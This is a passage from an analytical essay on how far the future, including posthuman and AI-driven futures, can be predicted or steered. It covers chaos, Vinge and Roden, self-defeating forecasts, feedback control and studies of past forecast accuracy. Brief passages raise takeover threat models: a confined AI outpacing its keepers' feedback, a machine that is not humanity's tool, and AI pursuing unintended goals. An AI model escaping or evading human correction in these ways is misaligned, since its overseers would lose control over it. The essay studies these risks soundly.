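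Some of the adjustments also seem to have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting states into a different model, the average improvement peaked at only 21%, on the fourth day. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they adjusted GraphCast itself instead of the starting state, which improved its forecasts by a similar amount. AI models may also be poorly suited to testing the barrier. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent ones and found that they did poorly at reproducing the rapid early growth of very small errors. Vonich and Hakim suggest that this growth may matter less to large weather systems than meteorologists have supposed. Even if they are right, they have not given forecasters a way to predict the weather a month ahead.

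Averages can stay predictable when details are not. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on 14 July 2040, but July there will almost certainly be warmer than January. Lorenz defined climate as the long-term statistics of the atmosphere. He distinguished the question of how climate will change over time from the question of how it would differ under other conditions, such as twice as much carbon dioxide in the air. People can answer the second question without predicting whether carbon dioxide will double. Steering requires conditional forecasts of this kind, and chaos in the daily weather doesn't rule them out.

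Slow processes also make prediction easier. Lorenz thought people could almost surely make an excellent forecast for a century ahead by predicting that the next ice age will not have begun.

It is unclear how closely human history resembles the climate. Nobody has measured how quickly errors double in forecasts of history, so we can't use the horizon formula to calculate how many years ahead it can be predicted. Climate scientists can run a model many times with extra carbon dioxide and many times without it, then compare the averages, but nobody has a comparably reliable model of a society with and without memory drugs. Lorenz also described systems with two or more possible climates, where chance may decide which one becomes permanent. If posthuman societies could settle into several very different permanent forms, an average over all of them would be a poor guide to the one we would get.

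Chaos can also give people influence that they cannot use. If tiny disturbances alter the weather weeks later, a person who opens a window may alter it too, but she cannot choose the resulting weather. Some philosophers worry that all our actions have large effects of this kind, which would leave us clueless about which actions are best.

### Predicting minds beyond the human

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write that story. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) extended this problem to the real future. He argued that once people create minds greater than their own, those minds will drive progress and may create still greater minds at ever shorter intervals. Vinge calls this event the Singularity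 and says that people will then have to discard their existing models of the world. He wrote that science fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". He could offer only analogies, such as the rise of humankind, for what would happen a month or two after the Singularity, or even a day or two after it.

Yet Vinge makes several predictions. He would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a range he bases largely on the trend in computer hardware. He expects competition between countries and companies to defeat any attempt to ban it. He also says that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, which is a prediction about the period after superhuman intelligence arrives. He thinks people can influence the result by setting the initial conditions, but that they would know little about how to do this well. He compares it to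 starting an avalanche, where it may not be clear which nudge is the right one.

The philosopher David Roden argues for a similar limit in *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013), without assuming that posthumans would be more intelligent than humans. He treats people and their languages, tools and institutions as parts of one network. Something descended from this network becomes posthuman when technical changes allow it, or one of its ancestors, to function and reproduce outside the network. A mobile phone does not qualify, because people have to build and charge it. Many different technologies might produce such a "disconnection", and Roden's definition does not specify what the resulting beings would be like.

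Roden argues that nobody can be sure a technology is feasible until somebody has built a working version. A disconnection would also be unprecedented. He therefore finds it plausible that people could not predict its morally important features from the starting conditions and would have to let the process run to discover them. In an earlier abstract, Roden (2011) considered whether a simulation could reveal these features in advance, but thought that any simulation powerful enough to do so might itself bring about a singularity.

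Roden thinks humans might come to understand posthumans once they exist, perhaps with help from beings who can think in both human and posthuman ways. Humans could then predict what similar posthumans would be like. He concludes that we have an interest in creating posthumans or becoming posthuman, because we cannot evaluate them otherwise.

People can sometimes predict unprecedented events. Nobody had exploded an atomic bomb before July 1945, but the physicists who built it knew roughly what it would do because they had a good theory of the nucleus. Nobody has a comparable theory of posthuman minds, but Roden's definition of posthumans does support a few predictions. Because posthumans would live independently of humans, they would have to obtain their own energy and materials and repair or replace their own parts. But we can't infer from this whether they would treat humans well.

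Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has used chess to argue that we can know something about minds greater than our own. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play just as well by making them. Its programmers could not predict all its moves, but they knew it would try to win. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that as we become more confident in a chess program's strength, we become surer that it will win and less sure of its next move.

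*Vingean uncertainty* also describes an imaginary player called RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using the probabilities you assign to Deep Blue's moves. If you can only guess at Deep Blue's next move and give each of 20 legal moves a 5% chance, RandomBlue plays each with a 5% chance. You then have the same expectations about either player's next move, but you should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. When Deep Blue makes a move that looks bad, it has probably found something you missed, whereas such a move from RandomBlue is probably just bad.

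This reasoning depends on knowing what Deep Blue was designed to do. If its programmers had designed it to lose as quickly as possible, its skill would be a reason to expect it to lose. The observer must also know that the opponent is weaker, since either of two equally strong programs could win. The rules of chess also define winning and limit the ways to achieve it, whereas a posthuman might find a course of action that no human had considered.

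We may know much less about posthumans' goals than about Deep Blue's. Deep Blue's programmers chose how it would evaluate its moves, but parents who alter an embryo's genes do not specify what their child will want. An enhanced adult may also change her mind. If a posthuman society contains many powerful beings with conflicting aims, we cannot predict the outcome just from knowing that each one is good at getting what it wants.

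*Vingean uncertainty* argues that people could learn something about a mind without knowing its final goals. If they found a huge alien machine, they might recognise its pipes and superconducting cables as efficient ways to move materials and energy. Energy is useful for almost any purpose, so people can reasonably expect capable posthumans to seek it. Predicting whether posthumans would leave enough for humans is much harder.

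Even a correct forecast about a stronger mind may give people no power over it. A chess player who correctly predicts that Deep Blue will win still loses. Deep Blue's programmers influenced the outcome by giving it a goal before the game began. Anyone who hopes to steer a posthuman future in this way would likewise need to act before the minds in it are too strong to correct.

### Forecasts that change what people do

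Unlike storms, people often change what they do when they hear a forecast. Popper called this the Oedipus effect. In the myth, a prophecy that Oedipus would kill his father led his parents to abandon him as a baby, so he later killed his father without recognising him.

A warning can make itself false. Suppose that an epidemic has an 80% chance of happening if nobody forecasts it, and that every 10 percentage points in the announced probability lead people to take precautions that reduce the chance by 6 points. If a forecaster announces 80%, the chance falls to 32% and the announcement is much too high. An accurate announcement p must satisfy

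p = 0.8 − 0.6p

which gives p = 0.5. If the forecaster announces 50%, people take just enough precautions to make the chance 50%.

The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani argued in 1954 that a forecaster can often account for how people will react to a public forecast, provided that their reactions change smoothly with the forecast. If their reactions change abruptly, an accurate public forecast may be impossible. Suppose a government does nothing when the forecast chance of an epidemic is below 50%, but closes the airports when it is 50% or more, which cuts the actual chance from 80% to 10%. Every forecast below 50% is then too low, and every forecast of 50% or more is too high.

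The most accurate forecast may not be the most useful one either. In the first example, announcing that the epidemic is certain would reduce its chance to 20%, although people might not believe the forecaster next time. A useful warning can also get a bad score. If the forecaster honestly puts the chance of an epidemic without precautions at 80%, and people then prevent it, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%.

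Other forecasts come true because people believe them. Suppose two countries would each prefer not to enhance their soldiers, but each will do it if it expects the other to. Both will enhance their soldiers if a trusted expert predicts an arms race, and neither will if the expert predicts restraint. Either forecast would be accurate, so the expert cannot use accuracy to choose between them. Vinge's prediction that competition will defeat every ban on superhuman intelligence could come true this way if enough governments believed it and decided that a ban was not worth trying.

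### Control by feedback

A thermostat can keep a room at about 20 degrees without a weather forecast. It turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough, so it responds to an open window or a sudden frost even if nobody expected either. The designer only has to predict that the heater, when on, will warm the room fast enough to make up for the heat that escapes.

People can use feedback to cope with some kinds of chaos, because they need to predict only as far as their next effective correction. If an error doubles every two days and they can correct it every four, it grows fourfold between corrections, and they can keep it under control by removing more than three quarters of it each time. But if they have to wait 20 days, the error grows about a thousandfold, and they may not be able to remove enough of it.

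Slow feedback can also make people overcorrect. Suppose a shower is 8 degrees too cold. Every minute, a person adjusts the tap by enough to remove the whole error she feels. If she feels the current temperature, she needs only one adjustment. If she feels the temperature from two minutes earlier, she keeps adding heat after the water is already warm enough. The shower is 16 degrees too hot after three minutes and 24 degrees too cold after seven, and the swings keep getting larger. If she removed only a quarter of the error she feels each minute, then even with the same delay the shower would stay within little more than a degree of the right temperature from the fourth minute onwards.

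Some enhancements would take most of a lifetime to evaluate. If parents alter a gene that affects their child's old age, it may take 70 years to learn its effects. If doctors offered the alteration to everyone in the meantime, a mistake could affect several generations before anyone noticed it.

With superhuman AI, events might move too quickly for human feedback. Vinge imagines a confined mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers. If the keepers took 30 seconds to notice a problem and respond, the mind would have had the equivalent of almost a year to plan.

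Feedback also cannot correct an irreversible mistake. Extinction is the clearest case, but a change could also be irreversible because it alters the people who would have to correct it. If an enhancement made everyone content with whatever happened to them, they would not want to undo it, even if people today would regard the result as a disaster.

Roden suggests that we should create posthumans to evaluate them, but by the time we could judge the result, we might be unable to reverse it. However, he allows that a disconnection could happen gradually. In that case, people might be able to study partly disconnected beings, some of whom could still talk to them, before deciding whether to go further.

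## How past technology forecasts turned out

Theory can show that some things are impossible to predict, but not how well people predict everything else. Several researchers have checked old technology predictions and calculated a hit rate, the share that came true. In the main studies of predictions more than ten years ahead, the hit rate ranges from 14% to 76%. Much of that gap comes from differences in what each researcher counted as a success.

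### Four attempts to count the hits

The survey of 1,500 predictions that Ihde mentioned in Metanexus is probably the work of George Wise, since Ihde gives the same years as Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976). That paper compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Ihde, following Nye, says fewer than a third of the predictions came true, while Wise reports that less than half had come true or were in progress. Both can be right if many predictions were still in progress in 1976. But including those makes Wise's count generous, since a prediction from 1900 had already had 76 years to come true.

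If Ihde meant Wise's survey, he was wrong that it left out the effects of inventions, but its findings on those effects support his case. Wise found that predictions about the effects of technologies were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technologies themselves. He also found that general technical expertise improved accuracy only slightly, if at all, and that specialists did no better in their own fields than anyone else. People who expected things to stay the same were right about as often as people who expected change.

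In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright asked eight people with experience in science and industry to rate each prediction from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant one that might still come true. About 45 of the 100 had an average rating of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate. The judges gave good ratings to the predictions that businesses would use computers everywhere and that satellites would broadcast directly to homes. Two of the four worst-rated predictions were about human hibernation, one for hours or days and the other for months or years.

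Under Albright's strict rule, a prediction failed if seven judges gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3. The judges also disagreed widely about how many of the innovations had happened, partly because Kahn and Wiener worded some of them so loosely ("new techniques for keeping physically fit"). The differences between fields are more informative than the overall figure. About 80% of the predictions about computers and communication were correct, against less than about 50% in every other field, including health and biotechnology, on which most hopes for altered humans depend. Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computers had been getting steadily better and cheaper for years, so forecasters had a trend to follow.

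Muehlhauser (2016) concludes in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list of 100 forecasts, which could mean several things. Muehlhauser found a clue in a second list, of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they called "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have thought each of the 100 forecasts was more than 83% likely. A forecaster who said 83% every time and was right 45% of the time would have a Brier score of 0.39, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by saying 50% every time.

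Although Kahn and Wiener were far too sure about inventions, elsewhere in the book they were sensibly cautious about steering the future. They said they would like to predict conditions in detail, see how these depended on present policy, and then change the policy to change the future. But they considered this reasoning "very tenuous" beyond five or ten years, and recommended building flexibility into programmes instead.

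The lowest hit rate comes from *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which tested whether a forecast's accuracy depended on its method, its time horizon, and seven other attributes. The study grew out of a project for the US Department of Defense. In the larger of the project's two rounds, analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, found 2,092 specific enough to assess, and managed to check 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

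Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so an event predicted for 20 years ahead could arrive up to 6 years early or late. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that about 38% of the forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those for 11 years or more. Because Fye and colleagues excluded forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, even the 14% figure is weak evidence about predictions for the middle of this century.

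Fye and colleagues found that only a forecast's method and time horizon made a statistically significant difference to its accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early.

Kott and Perconti, who were the chief scientist and the director of the US Army Research Laboratory, found that forecasts of military technology were much more accurate. They took 81 statements about what would exist by 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Four to ten senior army scientists judged each statement. A statement counted as entirely true if anyone in the technologically developed world had built the system and qualified it through tests, was selling it, or was using it, even experimentally.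 The judges could also give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76.

As in Albright's study, information technology was easier to predict. The 38 statements about sensors, communications, cyber warfare and command averaged 0.87, and the 43 about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti calculate that a difference this large would rarely arise by chance. But they treat the 81 statements as independent, and many of them probably came true because of the same trend towards smaller, cheaper electronics.

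The study has some flaws that make the forecasters look better and at least one that makes them look worse. Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to assess. They also turned hedged forecasts into firm ones, so that "possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available", which penalizes cautious forecasters. Most seriously, by their own account, they did not look for important technologies that nobody had predicted, so an army that believed all 81 statements could still have lost a war to a weapon that was not among them. Armies also fund what their analysts tell them to expect, so some of these forecasts may have helped bring about the technologies they predicted.

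Suppose someone in 1995 predicted a robotic scout vehicle for 2020, and an army had one in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count this as a success because the vehicle existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because the vehicle arrived before mid-2012, the earliest date they would accept. Someone deciding whether to fund robotics might be happy with the forecast, but someone who had to prepare for enemy robots would have faced them fifteen years sooner than expected.

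Forecasts that people will use a technology also seem to fail more often than forecasts that it will exist. Clemson University's lecture notes on Nye's work, *Is specific technological progress predictable?*, give the example of the picture phone, which AT&T showed at the 1964 World's Fair. It worked, but customers disliked the extra cost and did not want people to see them on the phone. Steven Schnaars, whose book *Megamistakes* features in *Back to the future again*, estimated that less than a quarter of predicted growth markets ever appear. This fits Bostrom's suspicion that it is easier to foresee what technology will make possible than what people will do with it.

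### Famous futurists

Graders disagree even more about individual futurists. By Ray Kurzweil's own count, 78% of his predictions were exactly right and about 3% were wrong. Volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, graded the predictions for 2019 that Kurzweil published in 1999 and judged more than half strongly wrong. The software engineer Dan Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, and found most of Alvin Toffler's and John Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score.

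Other assessments have been more positive. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports Paul Crabtree's finding that about 80% of the predictions in a 1901 book by H. G. Wells were at least partly right. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Excluding ambiguous cases, a little under half of Asimov's and Clarke's predictions had come true, and about a quarter of Heinlein's. In 2022 Karnofsky described the record of futurists as "fine", in response to people who dismiss all long-range forecasts because they think past futurists were hopeless.

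A grader's choices can greatly change a futurist's hit rate. Suppose that of 100 predictions, 40 were right, 20 partly right, 20 wrong and 20 too vague to judge. A strict grader who gives credit only for the fully right ones will report 40%. A lenient grader who discards the vague predictions and counts the partly right ones as right will report 60 out of 80, or 75%. Graders must also decide what counts as one prediction. If a futurist says that by 2020 most people will wear computers, talk to them and no longer own keyboards, a grader could count this as one false prediction or as three predictions, some of which may be true.

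Futurists who grade their own forecasts also remember what they meant, or believe they do, and can read a vague sentence in whichever sense came true. I would trust a stranger's grade more, though a stranger can be unfair by insisting on a sense that no reader at the time would have had in mind.

Karnofsky and Luu also use the record to answer different questions. A hit rate near one half for bold predictions is encouraging evidence that people can foresee something decades ahead, but it is a reason for caution about staking a policy on any one prediction. Luu's more useful finding may be that the people who predicted well had studied a subject in great detail, whereas Kurzweil based his predictions on exponential progress.

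### What a hit rate leaves out

A hit rate means little without a baseline, the rate that someone with no special knowledge could reach. The 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long-range forecasts could be better or worse than guessing, depending on when the predicted events tend to happen and whether they happen at all. Under the study's rule, a forecast that an event is 20 years away counts as correct if the event happens between year 14 and year 26, a span of 12 years. If such events were equally likely to happen at any time in the next 40 years, a person who always said "in 20 years" would be right 30% of the time, about twice as often as the forecasters. If the events were spread evenly over the next 100 years, the same person would be right 12% of the time, slightly less often than the forecasters. If half of those events never happened, the person would be right only 6% of the time,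 and the forecasters would look fairly skilful.

New Space Economy reports that six of the eight forecasting methods in the Defense Department project beat a theoretical random guess. In his 2019 survey for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser does not find the project's random guesses convincing. He would prefer to compare forecasts with a poll of educated people from the same time or a simple extension of the existing trend, but hardly anyone collected such comparisons when the forecasts were new.

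Muehlhauser hoped to learn from old forecasts how far Open Philanthropy should rely on its own, but his main finding was that one can learn very little from them. Many are too vague to judge. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" by 2000, which could mean one vaccine against everything or several vaccines that most people receive. Others are precise, but nobody has the figures to check them. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially. One of those sources counted only people aged 15 and over.

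Most of the old forecasters gave no probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration. Many had little reason to be accurate, since nobody planned to check. Muehlhauser found no sign that the people who ran or funded the most prominent long-range forecasting exercises ever scored the forecasts.

*How accurate are your forecasts* (2009), in which professional futurists discuss their own work, offers some reasons why forecasts go unchecked. Forecasts often belong to the client and stay secret. Futurists may offer a forecast as only one of many possibilities. Clients also act on a forecast soon after they receive it or not at all, so in a sense its eventual accuracy no longer matters to them. But it should matter to the next client, who has no other way to learn whether the futurist is worth paying.

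To get better evidence, Open Philanthropy commissioned a new study from the analysts behind the Defense Department project. Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis Longterm Forecasts Final Report* describes 769 forecasts looking ten or more years ahead, taken from 17 documents and covering economics and population as well as technology. All but eight were specific enough to assess. But Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the results, partly because the analysts treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen.

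One of the forecasts is hard to score. It was made in 1972 and predicted that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The concentration was about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 about five years later. The forecast was therefore false for 2000, but its timing was only five years off over a span of 28, which would pass the 30% rule. It was also a very good guide for someone planning climate policy in 1972, because the predicted concentration was within 3% of the true one.

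As one remedy for vague wording, Muehlhauser suggests naming judges in advance and forecasting their verdict. Two people with opposing views on a supposed new source of nuclear energy agreed to have three named physicists vote on it if the two could not settle the matter themselves by the end of 2018. People could do the same for "there will be transhumans by 2060", but they would then be predicting the judges' psychology as well as the technology, and would have to choose judges who were likely to be alive then.

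### Inventions and trends

According to Clemson University, Nye separates predictions, which inventors and utopian writers make about fundamentally new devices in the distant future, from forecasts, which cover improvements to existing technology over less than ten years. The records suggest that this distinction matters a great deal. Forecasters did best where they could measure a trend and extrapolate it, as with computers in 1967.

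Forecasts that simply extend the past can be hard to beat. In the 1970s a Harvard professor predicted the weather more accurately than the weather bureau by saying each day that it would be the same as the day before. War on the Rocks' *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* argues that the performance of weapons over time also follows curves that people can extend. Individual weapons scatter widely around the curve, but the curve still gives a useful range.

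A simple model shows how wide that range should be. Suppose that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock with standard deviation K. A forecaster estimates the average from m years of data and extends it τ years ahead. The standard deviation of the forecast's error is then

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The τ term under the root comes from future shocks. The τ²/m term comes from estimating the average from limited data, and it is the larger term in long forecasts because a small error in a line's slope causes a bigger miss the further the line is extended.

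Suppose that a treatment costs $100 today, that its cost has been falling by about 10% a year, that K is 0.15, and that there are 20 years of data. The central forecast is $61 after five years, with about a two-thirds chance that the cost will be between $42 and $88. After 20 years, the central forecast is $14 and the corresponding range is $5 to $35. The cost is harder to predict further ahead, with the top of the range about twice the bottom after five years and seven times the bottom after 20. But the forecaster can be more confident that the cost will have fallen, because the chance that the treatment will be no cheaper than today drops from about 26% after one year to 9% after five and 2% after 20.

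This result is favourable for anyone who needs only rough foresight, but it assumes that the trend will continue, and technologies differ greatly in whether it does. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend, while solar panels have become far cheaper since the 1950s. Progress also often follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the technology approaches a limit. Someone with data only from the fast stage cannot easily tell when it will end.

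Trends can help forecast some parts of a transhuman future, such as the cost of reading a human genome, which laboratories have recorded for years. Nobody has a comparable series for uploaded minds, because no mind has ever been uploaded, and forecasters can't work out from the speed of computers how much of a brain a computer would have to copy. They also can't infer from cheaper gene editing which changes parents will choose for their children. Kurzweil, for example, had a good trend in computing power, but he also predicted the products and habits that would follow from it, and he could not derive those from the trend.

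Steering a technology requires predicting the effects of different choices, and even a reliable trend is not enough for that. To predict what would happen if it doubled research spending or banned the research, a government has to find out what was causing the trend.

### AI as a current test

People can check AI forecasts unusually quickly because so much of the field's progress is measurable. In April 2025 a group that included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which companies use AI to speed up AI research and create superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Many of its figures could be checked within months. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that the best coding agents of mid-2025 would solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software bugs. The leading models were solving about 75% that August.

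In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They estimated that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but that the quantitative measures had advanced at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months, and the events it places at the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029 if nothing else changed. This calculation is crude because the scenario has progress accelerating as AI takes over more of the research, and a delay in reaching that stage might not delay everything after it by the same proportion.

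This is a good result compared with the older studies. The predictions were right about the direction of nearly everything and wrong about its speed by a third, which is better than Kahn and Wiener did. But Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own predictions after less than a year, and even the forecasters in Fye's study did comparatively well over short periods. A scenario is also hard to score as a forecast, because people can write one without thinking it more likely than not. Lifland's and Kokotajlo's own median dates for the most important developments were later than 2027.

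The predictions for 2025 were also mostly about computer performance and spending on computers, which forecasters have long found easiest to predict. The scenario's most consequential claims are about whether advanced AI systems would pursue goals their makers did not intend, and how companies and governments would respond. Accurate predictions of coding test scores are only weak evidence for those claims, just as being right about a machine did not ensure that Wise's forecasters were right about its effects.

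## How well experts judge probabilities decades ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists in politics and economics for probabilities, which most of the old technology forecasters had not given, so he could compare their forecasts with what happened. As Tetlock and colleagues later explained, the specialists struggled to beat people from other fields, and to beat simple base rates on changes of leader, policy and economic indicators. Tetlock did not find that experts predict no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, although people often cite his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) as proof of this. The specialists' accuracy fell as the events got further away. Tetlock has written that it "declined toward chance five years out", but in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Muehlhauser notes that the fall was smaller than he had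 assumed from that claim. The book has almost no evidence about longer periods, because few of the ten-year forecasts had come due by 2005.

### A test over 25 years

Tetlock had also asked some questions that looked 25 years ahead, and by 2022 he and his colleagues could score them. In 1988, 13 forecasters judged how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion. They gave separate probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters did the same for a slightly different list and also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. Four of the forecasters in 1988 and eleven in 1997 counted as experts on nuclear proliferation, and nine in 1997 counted as experts on borders.

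Three of the countries declared themselves nuclear powers: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. Across the three periods, the proliferation experts had a better average Brier score than the other forecasters, 0.034 against 0.057. When experts put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts, so they did not score better by raising the alarm about every country. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare and that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away", and North Korea held its first test nine years later.

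Low scores are easy to get when events are rare, so the experts' scores need a baseline. About 12% of the nuclear questions ended in a change within 25 years. Always forecasting 0% would have scored 0.12 on these questions, and always forecasting 12%, which requires knowing the base rate in advance, would have scored about 0.10. The experts' 25-year forecasts scored about 0.05.

Expertise gave no such advantage on borders. The border experts scored 0.097 on average and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Errors also grew 2.5 times faster with the length of the forecast than on the nuclear questions. Still, both groups' 25-year forecasts scored about 0.15, which is better than the 0.17 they would have scored by always giving the true base rate of 23%.

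Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the difference arises partly because the science needed to build a bomb is much better defined than the causes of secession. This explanation is plausible, though they thought of it after seeing the results. If it is right, specialists may be able to forecast the parts of a transhuman future that depend on known engineering requirements, but may do no better than other educated people at forecasting how states and peoples will respond.

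The study is weak evidence for anything so general. It had only fifteen proliferation experts, and most forecasters spent only about an hour on the nuclear questions. Forecasters had to answer in multiples of 10%, and to put zero for any chance they thought was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all their answers were zero. The statistical tests on the nuclear forecasts use 126 average scores, but these come from 42 questions about mostly the same countries, each asked for three periods, and only three countries ever changed. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance. They describe the questions as easy ones posed in a placid period of history.

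The experts' good record could also have turned out differently. In 1997 they gave an average chance of 11% that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the non-experts gave 18%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have scored 0.85 and the non-experts a better 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether the true yearly risk in that period was 5% or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear war would have been 28%.

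They therefore recommend scoring forecasts of catastrophes with the logarithmic rule instead. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it a 0.01% chance, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 0.9998. The logarithmic rule takes the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the first forecaster scores 4.6 and the second 9.2. This gives forecasters a much stronger reason to distinguish a 1% chance from a practically zero one.

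### How small yearly risks add up

Many of the risks in a transhuman future are of this kind, unlikely in any given year but present for a long time. If an event has the same chance f of happening each year, whatever happened in earlier years, then its chance of happening at least once in T years is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance that the world avoids it for a century is 0.99^100, or 36.6%. The chance that it happens during the century is therefore 63.4%. Adding the yearly chances wrongly gives 100%, and averaging them wrongly gives 1%.

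Tetlock and colleagues suspect that people asked for a probability often judge something else, such as how aggressive a government is, and turn that impression into a number. Since the government seems just as aggressive over 25 years as over five, the number changes too little. The first estimate also anchors later ones. The forecasters in the study raised their estimates for longer periods, and their answers fitted the formula for compounding probabilities better than they fitted simple addition. But most of those who gave an event a 10% chance or more in the first five years gave probabilities that were too low for the longer periods. Someone who says 10% for five years should say 41% for 25, unless they expect the danger to decline.

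The proliferation experts put the chance of nuclear war at 5% over ten years and 40% over a hundred, which matches a constant risk. The non-experts said 13% over ten years, which would compound to 75% over a century if the risk were constant, but they gave 42%. Some of them may have expected the risk to fall. Disagreement within the group would also lower its average for the century.

The same effect appears when one person is unsure about the yearly risk. Suppose someone thinks it is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The average is 1%, which would give a 63% chance over a century. But the chance is about 10% in the first case and 85% in the second, so the person should say 47%. People who put a best guess for the yearly risk into the formula therefore tend to overstate the danger over a long period, and the error can be large when the guess is poor.

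Compounding also affects how much a policy can achieve. If a government permanently halves a yearly risk of 1%, the risk over a century falls from 63% to 39%. If it halves the risk for only one year, the risk over the century falls by about 0.2 percentage points.

### The existential-risk tournament

Tetlock later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. The project identified "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on questions that mostly closed within six months. Muehlhauser gives some unpublished results in a footnote to his survey for Open Philanthropy. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance, but superforecasters did substantially better. The superforecasters were also about as accurate at 375 days as at 125, though a comparison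 across eight months is little help in estimating accuracy 25 years ahead. Muehlhauser thinks the results are compatible with superforecasters' skill declining fairly slowly over longer periods, but he says nobody can know.

In March 2022, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments work poorly for threats to human survival. Forecasters wait too long to learn whether they were right, and earlier events that indicate long-run outcomes are hard to find. That June the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works, began a tournament meant to address these problems. It asked 169 superforecasters and experts on various threats to estimate probabilities, had them debate their reasons for four months, and paid bonuses for persuading others.

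The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe, defined as more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. The two groups differed most over AI and least over nuclear war.

Few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this is less puzzling if people were looking for support for what they already believed than if they were carefully weighing evidence. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the next few years, when events could soon have proved them wrong. They also overestimated how worried the others were. Alternatively, participants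 may have kept their views because the debate was not very good. One recalled that feedback on a forecast often took more than a week to arrive, and that by then they had forgotten their own reasoning.

The experts were not a random sample of people who know about these threats. About 42% of them, and 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where many people were already concerned about extinction. The estimates may also depend on the answer format. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, but the tournament did not test this. Without such a test, it is unclear how meaningful the difference between 1% and 6% is.

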